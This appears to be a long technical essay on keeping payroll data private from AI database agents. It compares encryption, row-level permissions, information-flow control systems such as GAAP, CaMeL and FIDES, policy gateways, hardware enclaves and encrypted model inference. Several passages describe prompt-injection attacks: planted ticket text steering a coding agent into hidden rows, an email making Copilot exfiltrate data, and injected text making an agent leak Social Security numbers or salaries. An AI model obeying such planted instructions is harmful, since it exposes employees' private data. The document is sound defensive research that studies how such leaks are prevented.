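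Range searches show why encrypted search takes up space. One common method divides the possible salaries into blocks of different sizes and files each salary under every block that contains it. For salaries from 0 to 127 thousand, "above 75" becomes three blocks: 76 to 79, 80 to 95, and 96 to 127. Three tokens find Dana and Alice in the second block and Charlie in the third. Each salary needs eight index entries instead of one, and the search also reveals to the server that Dana and Alice are in the same block. MongoDB's *Encrypted Collections* warns that every encrypted field requires extra storage and writes.

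MongoDB says that a thief who copies the database from disk and memory between operations learns its size and some information about past operations. It does not guarantee protection against an intruder who stays in the system and watches queries, and it warns that range searches are especially exposed, even if the intruder sees only a few. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect the payroll from a dishonest host, who can watch queries in the same way.

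Queryable Encryption also does little to limit which data the asker can read. In MongoDB's example of a medical practice, the doctors' software has the keys and the receptionists' software does not. MongoDB uses one key for each encrypted field, so a person can have access to salaries but not to medical notes. But all five salaries are in the same field, so any key that lets Alice's software read Bob's salary also lets it read Charlie's. A database agent with the driver and its keys could decrypt the whole column, so it would still need a wrapper like *AgentCrypt*'s.

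### Which questions the agent could answer

A database agent could combine functional keys and owner-approved tokens. The language model reads Alice's question and picks one of the approved functions. A tool outside the model then applies the key or requests the token, so neither appears in the model's context.

| Question | What answers it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What does Bob earn? | Alice's own key for Bob's salary | 70,000 |
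| What is the average salary? | A key for the total, which everyone may have | 85,000 |
| Who works in sales? | A search token for "sales" | Alice and Bob |
| Who earns the most? | Only an answer that the employer encrypted in advance | Usually declined |
| What is my salary if Charlie earns over 100,000, and Bob's if not? | Nothing | Declined |
| Whose pay looks too low, given their reviews? | Nothing | Declined |

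The conditional question fails because no key that Alice or the agent has depends on Charlie's salary in the way the question requires. Search tokens could still reveal the answer, so the employer must be careful about which ones it issues. A token for salaries above 100,000 returns only Charlie's row, and seeing which row came back answers the question even if the row stays encrypted.

The model can still choose the wrong function, just as it could fetch the wrong row. If Alice asks for the average in sales and gets the company average of 85,000 instead of 80,000, nothing leaks. But the tool should label each number, for example "average of all five employees", so that she notices the error.

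The agent also needs some help from fixed software to decline a question. A language model with no figure to report may invent one, as happened in the *AskWearables* study, and Alice could not tell an invented salary from a real one. The wrapper can prevent this by inserting the numbers into the reply and rejecting any other number the model writes.

Functional keys and search tokens differ in what the employer can do after a mistake. Anyone holding a functional key can use it on any copy of the ciphertext without contacting a server, so the employer cannot withdraw the key or see how often somebody uses it. The employer can only encrypt future payrolls under a new public key. A search token has to go through the server, which can count searches, refuse the token after a set date, or stop accepting it. If strangers might trick the agent, tokens are therefore safer for anything that is not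 open to all staff.

People buy language models to answer questions like the last one in the table. It has no fixed formula, and the agent would need to read the reviews and the salaries to attempt it. The employer can periodically review the declined questions and approve some of them, but it has to check each new key against all the keys already in use.

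## Leaving the data readable and enforcing rules around the agent

An agent needs plaintext to judge whose pay looks too low, and encryption doesn't protect data once it is decrypted. Some people therefore argue that the danger lies in where the data goes next, and that the main defence should be fixed software that controls each step rather than encryption.

Ali and colleagues, whose gateway approves or blocks an agent's actions, write that the standard cipher they use for records "protects stored data, not exfiltration through an authorised tool". An agent permitted to read salaries and send email can leak a salary, however well the employer encrypted the disk. In a 2025 exploit called EchoLeak, a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of protected hardware for agents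 (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026). Copilot could already read that data, so encrypting it in storage would not have helped.

### Permissions on rows and users

The database itself enforces the oldest rules of this kind. An administrator can give a user access to a whole table or only to some columns. *Row Security Policies*, a section of the manual for the widely used free database PostgreSQL, describes a finer control that limits which rows each user's queries can return or change. For the payroll, the rule could let people read a row only if they are on its list of readers. If Alice's agent requests every salary, the database returns hers and Bob's but not the other three, whatever query the model wrote.

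This is fast and needs no cryptography, but it gets the average wrong. The database averages only the rows that Alice may see, so it returns 80,000 instead of 85,000, with no warning. In PostgreSQL, the employer can fix this with a function that runs with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's. The function would return only the company average, like the approved tools in *AgentCrypt*.

The agent must also log in as Alice. In PostgreSQL, superusers and accounts with a special exemption always bypass the row rules, and table owners normally do too. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, discussed a scenario in which a developer asks the coding agent Cursor to list the latest support tickets in a database hosted by Supabase. Cursor connects through an account that ignores the row rules, and a stranger has written instructions into one of the tickets.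 If the agent follows them, it can read data that the rules were supposed to hide.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* replied that the row rules remain fully enforced, that the agent in this case had higher privileges, and that no customer was known to have suffered such a leak. This is accurate, but row rules don't protect data from an agent whose account is allowed to bypass them.

If the agent has only the asker's permissions, planted instructions can make it read only what the asker may read. That limits the damage, but the database cannot control what the agent does with the rows it receives. After Alice's agent has read Bob's salary, the database cannot stop it from mailing the number to Evan or saving it in its memory, where another user's question may bring it up a week later. Karthikeyan and colleagues find the same gap in protocols that let an agent act on a user's behalf,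 because these protocols check authorisation only when the agent accesses the data.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control closes this gap by attaching a label to each value and checking the label before the value leaves. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend it to anyone who can adopt only one advanced defence. Of the mechanisms they compare, it is the only one that covers both leaks that build up over several steps and inferences that build up over a session.

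A label can be the set of people who may read a value. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that when software combines two values, the result's label contains only the people in both sets. This is the same intersection rule that *AgentCrypt*'s wrapper enforces by choosing an encryption key. Information-flow control enforces it by refusing to pass the value on.

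The difficulty, as before, is that nobody can follow a number through a language model. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, avoid this by making the model write a program instead of handling the data. Ordinary software can trace values through a program. They call their system GAAP, and designed it for personal assistants that handle passport numbers, passwords and similar data, so the user grants the permissions. In a payroll the employer would do so, and a request would work like this:

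1. Alice asks for an email with Bob's salary. The model receives her request, a description of the available tools, and the names of the private items, such as "Bob's salary", but none of the values.
2. The model writes a short program that fetches the item named "Bob's salary", puts it into a sentence and emails the sentence to Alice.
3. GAAP analyses the program and finds that the email would contain Bob's salary.
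4. GAAP runs the program as far as the email. It then looks up the pair "Bob's salary, Alice" in a table of permissions. If the table allows the pair, the email goes out. If there is no entry, GAAP asks the person in charge of the permissions and can save the answer for next time.
5. GAAP records in a log that Alice has received Bob's salary.

If planted text makes the model write a program that mails Charlie's salary to a stranger, the check in step 4 stops the program. The check does not depend on why the model wrote it.

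GAAP uses the log to track data that leaves and comes back. Suppose the agent writes Bob's salary into a shared file on Monday, with permission, and on Tuesday a different task reads the file and prepares an email to Evan. Without the log, GAAP would treat the file's contents as new data. The log shows that Bob's salary went into the file, so GAAP labels the contents accordingly and checks whether Evan may have them.

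These labels can spread too far because GAAP assumes by default that an outside service may return anything it has ever received. Written descriptions of each service, called annotations, narrow this assumption. An annotation might state that a food-ordering service can return the list of dishes but never the password. Annotations also identify the real recipient of a call, which for email is the address and not the mail server. Without annotations, GAAP would have to ask whether to share everything in the file system with everyone reachable by email. An annotation could also mark the output of an averaging tool as public, so that Alice could receive the average.

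Some tasks can't be finished by a program written in advance, because the model has to look at a document before deciding what to do. GAAP treats showing the model the document as a disclosure to the model provider and checks the permissions as usual. An agent could study the reviews and salaries together only if the employer lets the provider read them.

### What GAAP guarantees and what it costs

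Stanley and colleagues assume an attacker who sees everything the model reads, controls everything it writes and runs some or all of the outside services. They promise that GAAP keeps this attacker from learning any private data beyond what the permissions allow. The promise covers malicious model providers, planted instructions and honest mistakes. It depends on GAAP's own software, correct annotations and sensible permissions.

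GAAP does not cover private data that a user types into the request, or the times and order of requests. It also doesn't protect the agent's actions, so planted text could make the agent delete a file or cancel a meeting, as long as no private data went to the wrong party.

The researchers tested GAAP with GPT-5 on 20 tasks that used 48 tools. In one attack, planted text told the agent to add the user's Social Security number, a US national identifier, to every tool call. For comparison, they tested an unprotected agent, an agent with a second model as judge, and Conseca, in which an isolated model writes a policy for each tool call. They also measured how many tasks each system completed without an attack, on their own tasks and on AgentDojo:

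| System | Social Security attack succeeded | Own tasks completed | AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Second model as judge | 15% | 75.0% | 69.8% |
| Conseca | 0% | 72.0% | 45.3% |
| GAAP | 0% | 76.0% | 64.6% |

In another attack, planted text replaced the user's phone number with their Social Security number. The judge and Conseca let it through every time, because nine digits in a phone field look harmless. GAAP blocked it because its label records where the value came from, whatever the field is called. But the attack applied to only two tasks, 10% of the total. As with *AgentCrypt*, GAAP's zeros mainly show that the software works as designed.

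GAAP completed five percentage points fewer of Stanley and colleagues' own tasks than the unprotected agent did, and the gap was more than 15 points on AgentDojo. They describe the effect on usefulness as insignificant, which fits the first result but not the second. The tasks took 13% longer on average with GAAP, but model charges were slightly lower because the model did not have to reprocess a growing conversation.

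GAAP also interrupted the user 39 times over the 20 tasks, about twice per task, compared with five requests for Conseca. Saving the user's answers reduces the interruptions over time. When the permissions were reset after every task, the count rose to 58. But a user who gets two questions per task may stop reading them, and a careless yes stays in the table. For a payroll, the employer can avoid most of this by filling in the table beforehand.

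### CaMeL and FIDES

Two earlier systems, both from 2025, also use information-flow control but trust more of the agent. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which splits the work between two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads untrusted text and extracts information from it, such as an email address. Planted instructions can reach only the second model, so they can change a value but not the plan. The software that runs the program records each value's source and permitted readers, and checks both before every tool call.

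The design works only if the request and the planning model are trustworthy. It also cannot handle requests like "do what this file says", because the planning model never reads the file. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs. They translate the program into a diagram of its possible steps, and a standard verification tool searches for a path that breaks a rule. An employer could use this to reject a plan whose errors would otherwise appear only halfway through, such as one that changes a salary without an approval step first.

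FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text and shows the model only a name for it. The model can pass the text to another tool without reading it, or ask an isolated second model a question about it. If the answer is limited to yes or no, planted text can influence only one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction.

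| System | Models it must trust | What else it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| GAAP | None | Permissions, annotations and its own software |
| CaMeL | The planning model | The user's request, some tools' output, and the policies |
| FIDES | The main model | The user's request, tool descriptions, and the labels on data |

CaMeL and FIDES get something in return for this trust, because they also prevent planted text from triggering harmful actions that leak nothing.

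With its rules switched on, FIDES stopped every attack in Costa and colleagues' test on AgentDojo, where 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. However, the test favored FIDES because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which an employer cannot know in advance. FIDES with GPT-4o also completed fewer tasks under its rules, averaging about 50% across the four AgentDojo environments, compared with about 84% for the unprotected agent. An ordinary agent under similar rules completed only 42%, and FIDES's lead over that agent grew to 16 points with the stronger model o1. Newer models would probably further reduce the loss in task completion.

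FIDES does not stop the trick question about Charlie. The agent sends Alice one of two salaries, both correctly labelled and both ones she may read, so every check passes. But Alice can infer from which salary she receives whether Charlie earns over 100,000. Costa and colleagues prove that labelled values do not flow directly to the wrong people, but their proof does not cover information revealed by the agent's choices. They argue that preventing this as well would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret. GAAP's analysis traces private data into the contents of each call, so it would also miss this leak if it ignored the conditions under which a call happens.

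*AgentCrypt*'s wrapper handles the trick question because it counts everything the agent has read as an input, not because of its encryption. An information-flow system could use the same strict rule, and it would block just as many harmless answers.

Karthikeyan and colleagues call *AgentCrypt* the first framework for agents with formal security guarantees. Costa and colleagues published their proof seven months earlier, in May 2025. Their proof covers a weaker property, but it still gives a formal guarantee that does not depend on the model resisting attacks.

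### Adding one layer of rules at a time

Most companies will not rebuild their agents around labelled programs, and will instead add checks in front of the tools. Ali and colleagues measured what each check contributes. They generated 2,000 artificial requests, of which 1,093 were attacks and 555 were legitimate requests that should go through. (The rest were harmless but not permitted.) They then repeated the test with nine more sets of requests. The averages over all ten were:

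| Checks in force | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions by job role | 70.5% | 0% |
| Plus a check that the data belongs to the asker's own organisation | 74.3% | 0% |
| Plus four fixed policy rules and a risk score | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| Plus signed credentials, proof of the software in use, or both | 77.5% | 4.3% |

Conventional permissions provide most of the protection. The policy engine adds 2.3 points and wrongly refuses about one legitimate request in 23. The cryptographic checks add less than a point, but only they can catch an attacker who uses a forged or borrowed credential to request something the credential's supposed owner is allowed to have.

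In the first set, 10% of the attempts to send data out succeeded under every combination of checks, as did 46.6% of the attacks by planted instructions. These attacks used a permitted tool on permitted data, so rules about who may use what could not detect them. Encrypting the records did not change the number of attacks blocked, which fits the argument against relying on encryption. But the test did not include a thief copying the disk, so it could not show how well encryption protects stolen data.

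The table shows which checks overlap, but the percentages don't show how often a real agent would leak data. The tests used no language model, the requests were rows of attributes drawn at random, and the same researchers wrote the rules and designed the attacks.

In the AgentDojo replay, the gateway blocked 88.9% of the attackers' goals and left 91 of 97 user tasks unaffected. This test did not use a live model either. Ali and colleagues fed the benchmark's recorded tool calls to the gateway, as if an agent had obeyed every planted instruction, and counted an attack as blocked if the gateway refused at least one of its calls. A live agent might ignore the instruction or try another route after a refusal. The 88.9% covers only 588 cases, because another 361 could not be judged this way.

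The gateway used two rules. The recipient of any action had to appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory, and risky actions such as deletion needed a matching word in the request. These rules blocked 99% of attacks on the banking and office tasks, but only 75% on the Slack tasks and 66% on the travel tasks. The attacks that got through directed harmful actions at permitted recipients, for example by sending a colleague a link to a fraudulent site. Five of the six legitimate tasks that failed involved inviting someone whose address the agent had found on a web page.

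In the payroll example, these rules would stop the agent from mailing salaries to a stranger, but not from telling Alice what Charlie earns, because Alice is a permitted recipient and the gateway does not check the content of what she receives. Preventing that disclosure requires labels on the data.

### Protecting the rules from the host

All these systems rely on software that may run on somebody else's machine. Whoever controls that machine can read the salaries from its memory or switch off the checks. An enclave is meant to prevent both. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps out the operating system and the machine's administrators. Intel's SGX protects part of a program this way, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the graphics chip, which matters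 if the model itself reads salaries.

The employer still has to know that the right software is running in a real enclave before sending it any data. The check is called remote attestation:

1. The employer computes a fingerprint of the approved software, a short value that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The host loads the software into an enclave, and the processor computes the fingerprint of what it loaded.
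3. The employer sends a fresh random number, so that the host cannot reuse an old report.
4. The processor produces a report containing the fingerprint, its firmware version, the random number and a public key that the enclave has just created. It signs the report with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
5. The employer checks the signature and every item in the report. If all are correct, it encrypts the payroll's decryption key so that only the enclave can open it, and sends it.

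Databases have used enclaves for years. *Pushing the Limits of Encrypted Databases with Secure Hardware* (Antonopoulos, Arasu and colleagues, 2018) describes a design in which an ordinary database server handles most of the processing and calls an enclave only to operate on encrypted values. Suppose someone asks who in engineering earns more than 75,000. The server uses its readable index to find Charlie, Dana and Evan. The enclave decrypts their salaries, compares each with 75,000, and returns yes, yes and no. The owner decides in advance which operations the enclave may perform on each column.

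An enclave can add, compare and match text on the same encrypted column, which no single one of CryptDB's encryption methods could do. But the host sees the results of all three operations, and enough comparisons with known numbers would reveal a salary. Antonopoulos and colleagues conclude that even with a flawless enclave, an encrypted database cannot support every standard query and always run fast without leaking something. Putting the entire database inside the enclave hides more, but then any bug in a large program could expose the secrets.

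Computing in an enclave is much faster than computing on ciphertexts. Forough and colleagues estimate that fully homomorphic encryption and similar methods slow a computation by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In 2025, Marcin Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models in enclaves and found that Intel processors lost less than 10% of their throughput and the H100 lost 4% to 8%. Work that constantly moves data in and out of protected memory slows down more. The slowdown is small enough for an employer to run the whole rule-enforcing system in an enclave.

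### Attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026

The protection depends on the chip, and researchers have repeatedly broken it. Two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, use a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both exploit the deterministic memory encryption in current server enclaves. The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so an attacker who watches the memory can recognise repeated values, just as a thief can match equal salaries in a deterministically encrypted payroll.

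*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that the TEE.fail attack extracted the key used for Intel TDX's attestation. A host with such a key can sign a false report in step 4 that makes an ordinary program look like an enclave, then receive the payroll's decryption key in step 5.

Correcting this flaw requires new hardware. *TEE Anchor* points out that the attacker needs physical access, so machines in a guarded data centre are harder to attack. This is reassuring if the employer fears a thief or a rival customer of the same cloud company, but less so if the employer fears the cloud company itself, whose staff can enter the building.

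Other attacks need no device. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret, so a host who has it could pass off a vulnerable machine as fully updated. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites TDXploit, an attack that runs a TDX machine one instruction at a time and monitors its use of the processor's cache. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) lists another that measures power consumption remotely.

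An enclave therefore makes it harder and riskier for a host to read the payroll, but it gives much less assurance than good encryption whose key the host never has. That may be enough for salaries, but an employer should be more reluctant to rely on it for data that must stay secret for decades, especially on older processors.

Even a perfect enclave does not restrain the agent inside it. Attestation proves which program is running but not that it will behave well, and nobody can reliably predict how a language model will behave. Forough and colleagues point out that an agent misled by planted text can still leak data through its answers and tool calls. The GitHub attack would have worked just as well on an agent inside an enclave. The software that checks labels and permissions should run in the enclave, so that the host cannot tamper with it. If the model works only with the names of private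 items, as in GAAP, it can run outside the enclave.

### Relaying agents and unchecked paths

Karthikeyan and colleagues object that rules leave data exposed to every agent that passes it on. If a help desk relays Bob's salary to Alice, information-flow control treats the help desk as another recipient that needs permission. The employer must then either let the help desk read the salary or leave Alice without an answer. Encrypting the salary at the source lets the help desk relay it without reading it.

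This objection is sound, but it supports encrypting messages, which a rule-based system can also do. Once the checking software confirms that Alice may read the salary, it can encrypt the salary for her and let any agent deliver the ciphertext.

The other objection is that rules fail if they miss a single path. One forgotten network connection, or one tool the gateway does not cover, lets the agent send out whatever it has read, whereas ciphertext stays unreadable however it leaves.

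How much an unchecked path weakens the case for rules depends on what the agent has read. Such a path is just as dangerous at *AgentCrypt*'s Level 3, where the agent reads plaintext, but less dangerous at Level 2, where it receives only ciphertexts. GAAP's model has no salary to leak while it works with names alone, but the program it writes handles the real salary, so everything that program sends out must pass through the checks.

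## Whether the agent needs to read the data

How much an agent can do with names alone depends on the question. To find out what Bob earns, it needs only the right row and column. To explain why engineering is paid more than sales, it has to see one result before choosing the next query. To say whose pay looks too low given their reviews, it has to read the reviews or have another model do so.

If most questions are lookups and totals, the employer can keep plaintext from the agent with little downside. If many questions require the agent to read the data, either the language model has to run on encrypted data, or the employer has to let the model read plaintext and rely on rules to contain it.

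### Lookups and totals

Database agents usually write their queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. For example, the query for the average salary is `SELECT AVG(salary) FROM payroll`. To write it, the model needs the table and column names but none of the salaries. The database computes the answer, and ordinary software can put it into the reply.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) examines an SQL agent of this kind. In the unprotected version, the model reads the result of each query, writes Python code to analyse or chart it, and repeats these steps as needed. In the safer version, the model writes the query and the analysis code in advance, and only the code handles the data. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the distribution of salaries in a department. The model does not need to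 see the salaries to write a query that fetches them and a program that charts them.

They judge that the safer agent can write a single query and chart the result as well as before, though they did not measure this. They designed it to keep instructions planted in the database from reaching the model, but the design also helps with secrecy, since a model cannot repeat a salary it has never read. The chart still needs the same permission checks as any other answer.

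### Hiding the question as well

Even a question and a list of column headings can reveal private information to the model provider. For example, a hospital's table may have a column called "hiv_status", and a question may name a patient. *MaskSQL* (Abedini, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2025) replaces such words with symbols before a remote model receives them, including those in a question like "How many employees in sales earn over 75,000?"

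1. Small models on the employer's own machine discard irrelevant tables and columns, then match the words of the question to the remaining tables, columns and values.
2. Software replaces the matched words. The question becomes "How many T1 in V1 C2 over V2?", with a note that V1 is a value in column C3.
3. A large remote model writes the SQL query in these symbols and checks it for mistakes.
4. Local software restores the real names and runs the query. A small local model then reads the result and corrects any remaining errors.

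The researchers tested this on 300 difficult questions from BIRD, a benchmark that pairs questions with correct SQL queries. The local model was Qwen-2.5-7B and the remote model was GPT-4.1, both now old.

| Method | Correct answers | What the remote provider receives |
|---|---|---|
| Best method using only small local models | 50.7% | Nothing |
| MaskSQL, hiding all names, headings and values | 55.7% | Masked question and headings |
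| MaskSQL, hiding only people's names, occupations and places | 62.7% | Partly masked question and headings |
| GPT-4.1 asked directly | 75.7% | Question and headings |

Full masking scores 20 percentage points lower than asking GPT-4.1 directly. It beats the best local method by only five points, or 15 questions, and a newer local model might well close that gap.

The last row of the table is better evidence on whether an agent must read the data. GPT-4.1 received the question and the headings but no query results, and it still wrote a correct query for three out of four difficult questions. Neither method showed the remote model the data, so the 20-point loss comes from hiding the words of the question.

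The masking also leaks a good deal. MaskSQL hid only 61.4% of the sensitive words in the questions. When Abedini and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to guess the hidden words from their context, it recovered about a quarter of them. These figures suggest that fewer than half of the sensitive words stayed secret. Even with perfect masking, GPT-4.1 could guess about 14% of the sensitive words. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of masking in general, that it offers no guarantee because an attacker can often infer the missing words from the ones that remain.

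The small local model that reads the result in the last step could also leak it. An employer who assumes that agents leak should leave that step out or treat this model like any other agent that has read the payroll.

### Questions that take several looks

The average salary is 88,333 in engineering and 80,000 in sales. An analyst who wondered why might look at the individual salaries, notice Charlie's 120,000, and recalculate without him. The engineering average then falls to 72,500, so his high salary explains the whole difference. An agent that cannot see the results has no particular reason to try leaving Charlie out.

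The main loss that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues identify in their safer SQL agent is that it can no longer judge whether the data it has fetched is enough to answer the question. An agent that cannot read the data can also get simple questions wrong when a query goes wrong. In an example from Abedini and colleagues, the user asks about patients who are HIV "positive", but the database records this as the number 1, so a search for the word finds nobody. An agent that sees the empty result can check how the column stores its values and try again, while one that cannot see it may report that there are no such patients.

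The agent can recover some of this ability by planning for several outcomes. It could write a program that computes the average and the median for each department and, if they differ by more than 5%, repeats the calculation without the highest salary. Engineering's median is 80,000, well below its average, so the program would find the explanation without showing the model any numbers. GAAP's model writes programs this way, but it has to include the check for an unusually high salary without any evidence that there is one.

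Errors in format are easier to prevent. The employer can give the agent an invented payroll with the same headings and codes as the real one, and the agent can test its queries on it repeatedly. Better descriptions also help. In *AgentCrypt*, adding column headings stopped the agents from choosing the wrong medical database.

Another option is to show the agent only error messages and the number of rows found. But a row count can also leak private data. Counting the people called Charlie who earn over 100,000 gives either one or zero, which shows whether he earns more than that. Repeating the count with other thresholds would reveal his salary, as with the conditional question. Feedback to the agent therefore has to pass the same checks as answers to people.

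### Searching encrypted documents

Performance reviews are free text, and no column heading shows what they contain. The usual way to answer questions from documents is retrieval-augmented generation, which *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes in three stages. First, software splits the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. Next, the retriever converts the question the same way and fetches the closest passages. Finally, a language model reads the question and those passages and writes the answer.

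Encryption can protect the search without protecting the documents when they are read. Who can read them depends on who holds the decryption key and whether the stored copies are encrypted at all.

In *GoldenRetriever* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), the server that runs the language model holds the key. A separate retrieval server stores the documents in plaintext as lists of tokens, the numbered pieces of words that language models work with.

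1. The user's software turns the question into a list of 384 numbers, encrypts it with the language-model server's public key, and sends it to the retrieval server.
2. The retrieval server multiplies the encrypted list by each document's list, number by number, and adds the products. This gives every document an encrypted score.
3. A polynomial turns each score into roughly 1 if it is above a chosen threshold and roughly 0 if it is below.
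4. The retrieval server multiplies every token in a document by that document's 1 or 0, and sends all the documents on, still encrypted.
5. The language-model server decrypts them. The rejected documents consist of zeros, and the model reads the others.

A result that is only roughly 1 is not accurate enough for the fourth step. If the result is 0.98, token number 60,000 becomes 58,800, which represents a different piece of text. Gao and colleagues apply a second polynomial, 35*x*⁴ − 84*x*⁵ + 70*x*⁶ − 20*x*⁷, which is almost flat near 0 and 1. It turns 0.98 into about 0.999995. The token number is then off by only about 0.3, which rounding corrects.

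With 100 documents per question, the system found both relevant documents every time and recovered every token. It took 1,052 seconds per question on ordinary processors, compared with 3.7 seconds without encryption and 16,580 seconds for an encrypted method that ranks the documents. With 1,000 documents it took 4,361 seconds.

The perfect accuracy was easier to reach because most of the other documents belonged to unrelated questions. Someone also has to set the threshold without seeing any scores, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 lost half of the relevant documents.

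Applied to the payroll, this design would leave every review readable on the retrieval server and let the language model read the selected ones. It protects the asker, because the retrieval server's operator cannot see the question or which reviews matched. The reviews have no protection from either server's operator.

*PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) encrypts the documents too, and the client holds the key. The server groups similar documents and links neighbouring ones without decrypting them, so a search can skip most of the collection. In one mode, the server searches alone, using polynomials to approximate comparisons. In the other, the client decrypts distances during the search and tells the server where to look next.

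On 100,000 samples from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with source documents, the first mode took 1.29 seconds and found 72.45% of what it should have. With the client's help, the search took 7.91 seconds and found 74.45%. PRAG is much faster than GoldenRetriever because it examines only part of the collection, but this lets the server see which encrypted entries each search visits.

PRAG hides the reviews from the storage host, but the client decrypts the passages and gives them to the language model in plaintext. The prototype also uses OpenAI's embedding service, which normally runs on OpenAI's computers, so an employer would need a local embedding model to keep the text private. The system's only key decrypts the whole collection, so the employer would have to hold it and decide which passages to release.

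### Running the language model on ciphertexts

To hide the reviews from the model provider as well, the employer can encrypt them under its own key and have the provider run the model on the ciphertexts. Only the employer can decrypt the output. Much of a language model's work is multiplication by fixed numbers, which fully homomorphic encryption handles fairly well. But the provider must use polynomials to approximate exponentials, division and other functions the model needs, and must refresh the noise in the ciphertexts many times during the long computation.

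The computation has two parts. The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, then produces the reply one token at a time, with another pass for each. It stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again.

CryptoGen, the system in *Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026), keeps this cache encrypted and avoids many of the polynomials by involving the client. When the model reaches a difficult function, the server subtracts a random number from the encrypted value and sends the difference to the client, which decrypts it. The server keeps the random number, so neither has the original value. They compute the function together from these two parts, and the client encrypts its share of the result and sends it back.

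CryptoGen ran GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, and its predictions were almost as accurate as without encryption, but the client has to stay online throughout. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) removed this requirement. The server chooses each new token under encryption and adds it to the text without learning which token it chose. Because the encrypted computation is approximate, the server sometimes chooses a different token than the unencrypted model would.

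*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen et al., 2026) and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang et al., 2026) describe two other systems that run Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. The reported times include processing the prompt but not generating the reply.

| System | Model | Processing the prompt | Each new token | Hardware |
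|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 | – | About 200 seconds after 128 tokens, 790 after 512 | One 16-core processor |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 | 4,630 seconds | 544 seconds | One H100 graphics chip |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 366 seconds | – | One H100 |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 94.5 seconds | – | One H100 |

You et al. reduced the time to 25.3 seconds with eight H100s. Each CryptoGen figure is the measured time for one of GPT-2's 12 layers, multiplied by 12.

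Writing is still far too slow. At Kanpak and Unat's speed, a reply of 50 tokens, or about 40 words, would take nearly nine hours, and GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards. But encrypted writing could probably become several times faster. Each new token requires 1,072 noise refreshes at 0.37 seconds each, which account for about 395 of the 544 seconds. Software from You and colleagues performs a refresh in 0.019 seconds on the same type of chip, but the two systems use different settings, so the faster refresh step cannot simply be added to Kanpak and Unat's system.

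If the employer needs only a short verdict, such as a rating from 1 to 5, reading is much more practical because a single pass over the review can produce it. At 94.5 seconds each, five short reviews would take about eight minutes on one H100, and 10,000 would take about 11 days. The employer would need to do this only once per review and could store the ratings in a new column. An agent could then plan an ordinary query about pay and performance without reading anything. However, somebody has to decide in advance what to extract, and a rating column would not help with a later question about who has asked to work abroad.

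Encryption also prevents the model from acting on what it reads. If the model outputs an encrypted request for another document, the host cannot read the request and so cannot fetch the document. The employer's software has to decrypt each request and carry it out. Encrypted models are therefore better suited to reading one text at a time than to running a whole agent.

Ganesh and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that cryptographic methods remain "far too expensive" for language models. They point to difficult functions, the need to rebuild the software that serves the models, and heavy communication in systems that involve the client. They say these problems limit the methods to toy models or shallow networks.

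That description is out of date, since Fan and colleagues had run all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B a month earlier. The conclusion about the computation required still holds for conversation and for long written answers. It is weaker for short judgements on very private text, where a wait of a minute or two may be acceptable. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that a company handling confidential documents might benefit.

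### Letting a trusted model read

The employer can also let a model read the plaintext but restrict its output. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a pattern that gives each document to its own isolated model, which may return only a fixed type of answer, much like the second model in FIDES. Planted text in one review can then distort only the verdict on that review.

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind take the idea further by proposing that a capable model act as a neutral party between people who do not want to show each other their data. The model would have limits on its inputs and outputs, operate under information-flow control, and keep no memory afterwards. They argue that this would allow private computations that are currently too large or complex for cryptography.

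In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, Bruce Schneier gives the example of two people who want to know which of them earns more without revealing their incomes. Cryptography can solve that problem, but it has no practical way to judge which of two business plans is riskier. Two people who trust the same model could give it both plans, read its answer and then delete the model. In March 2025 Schneier called the idea "mostly science fiction".

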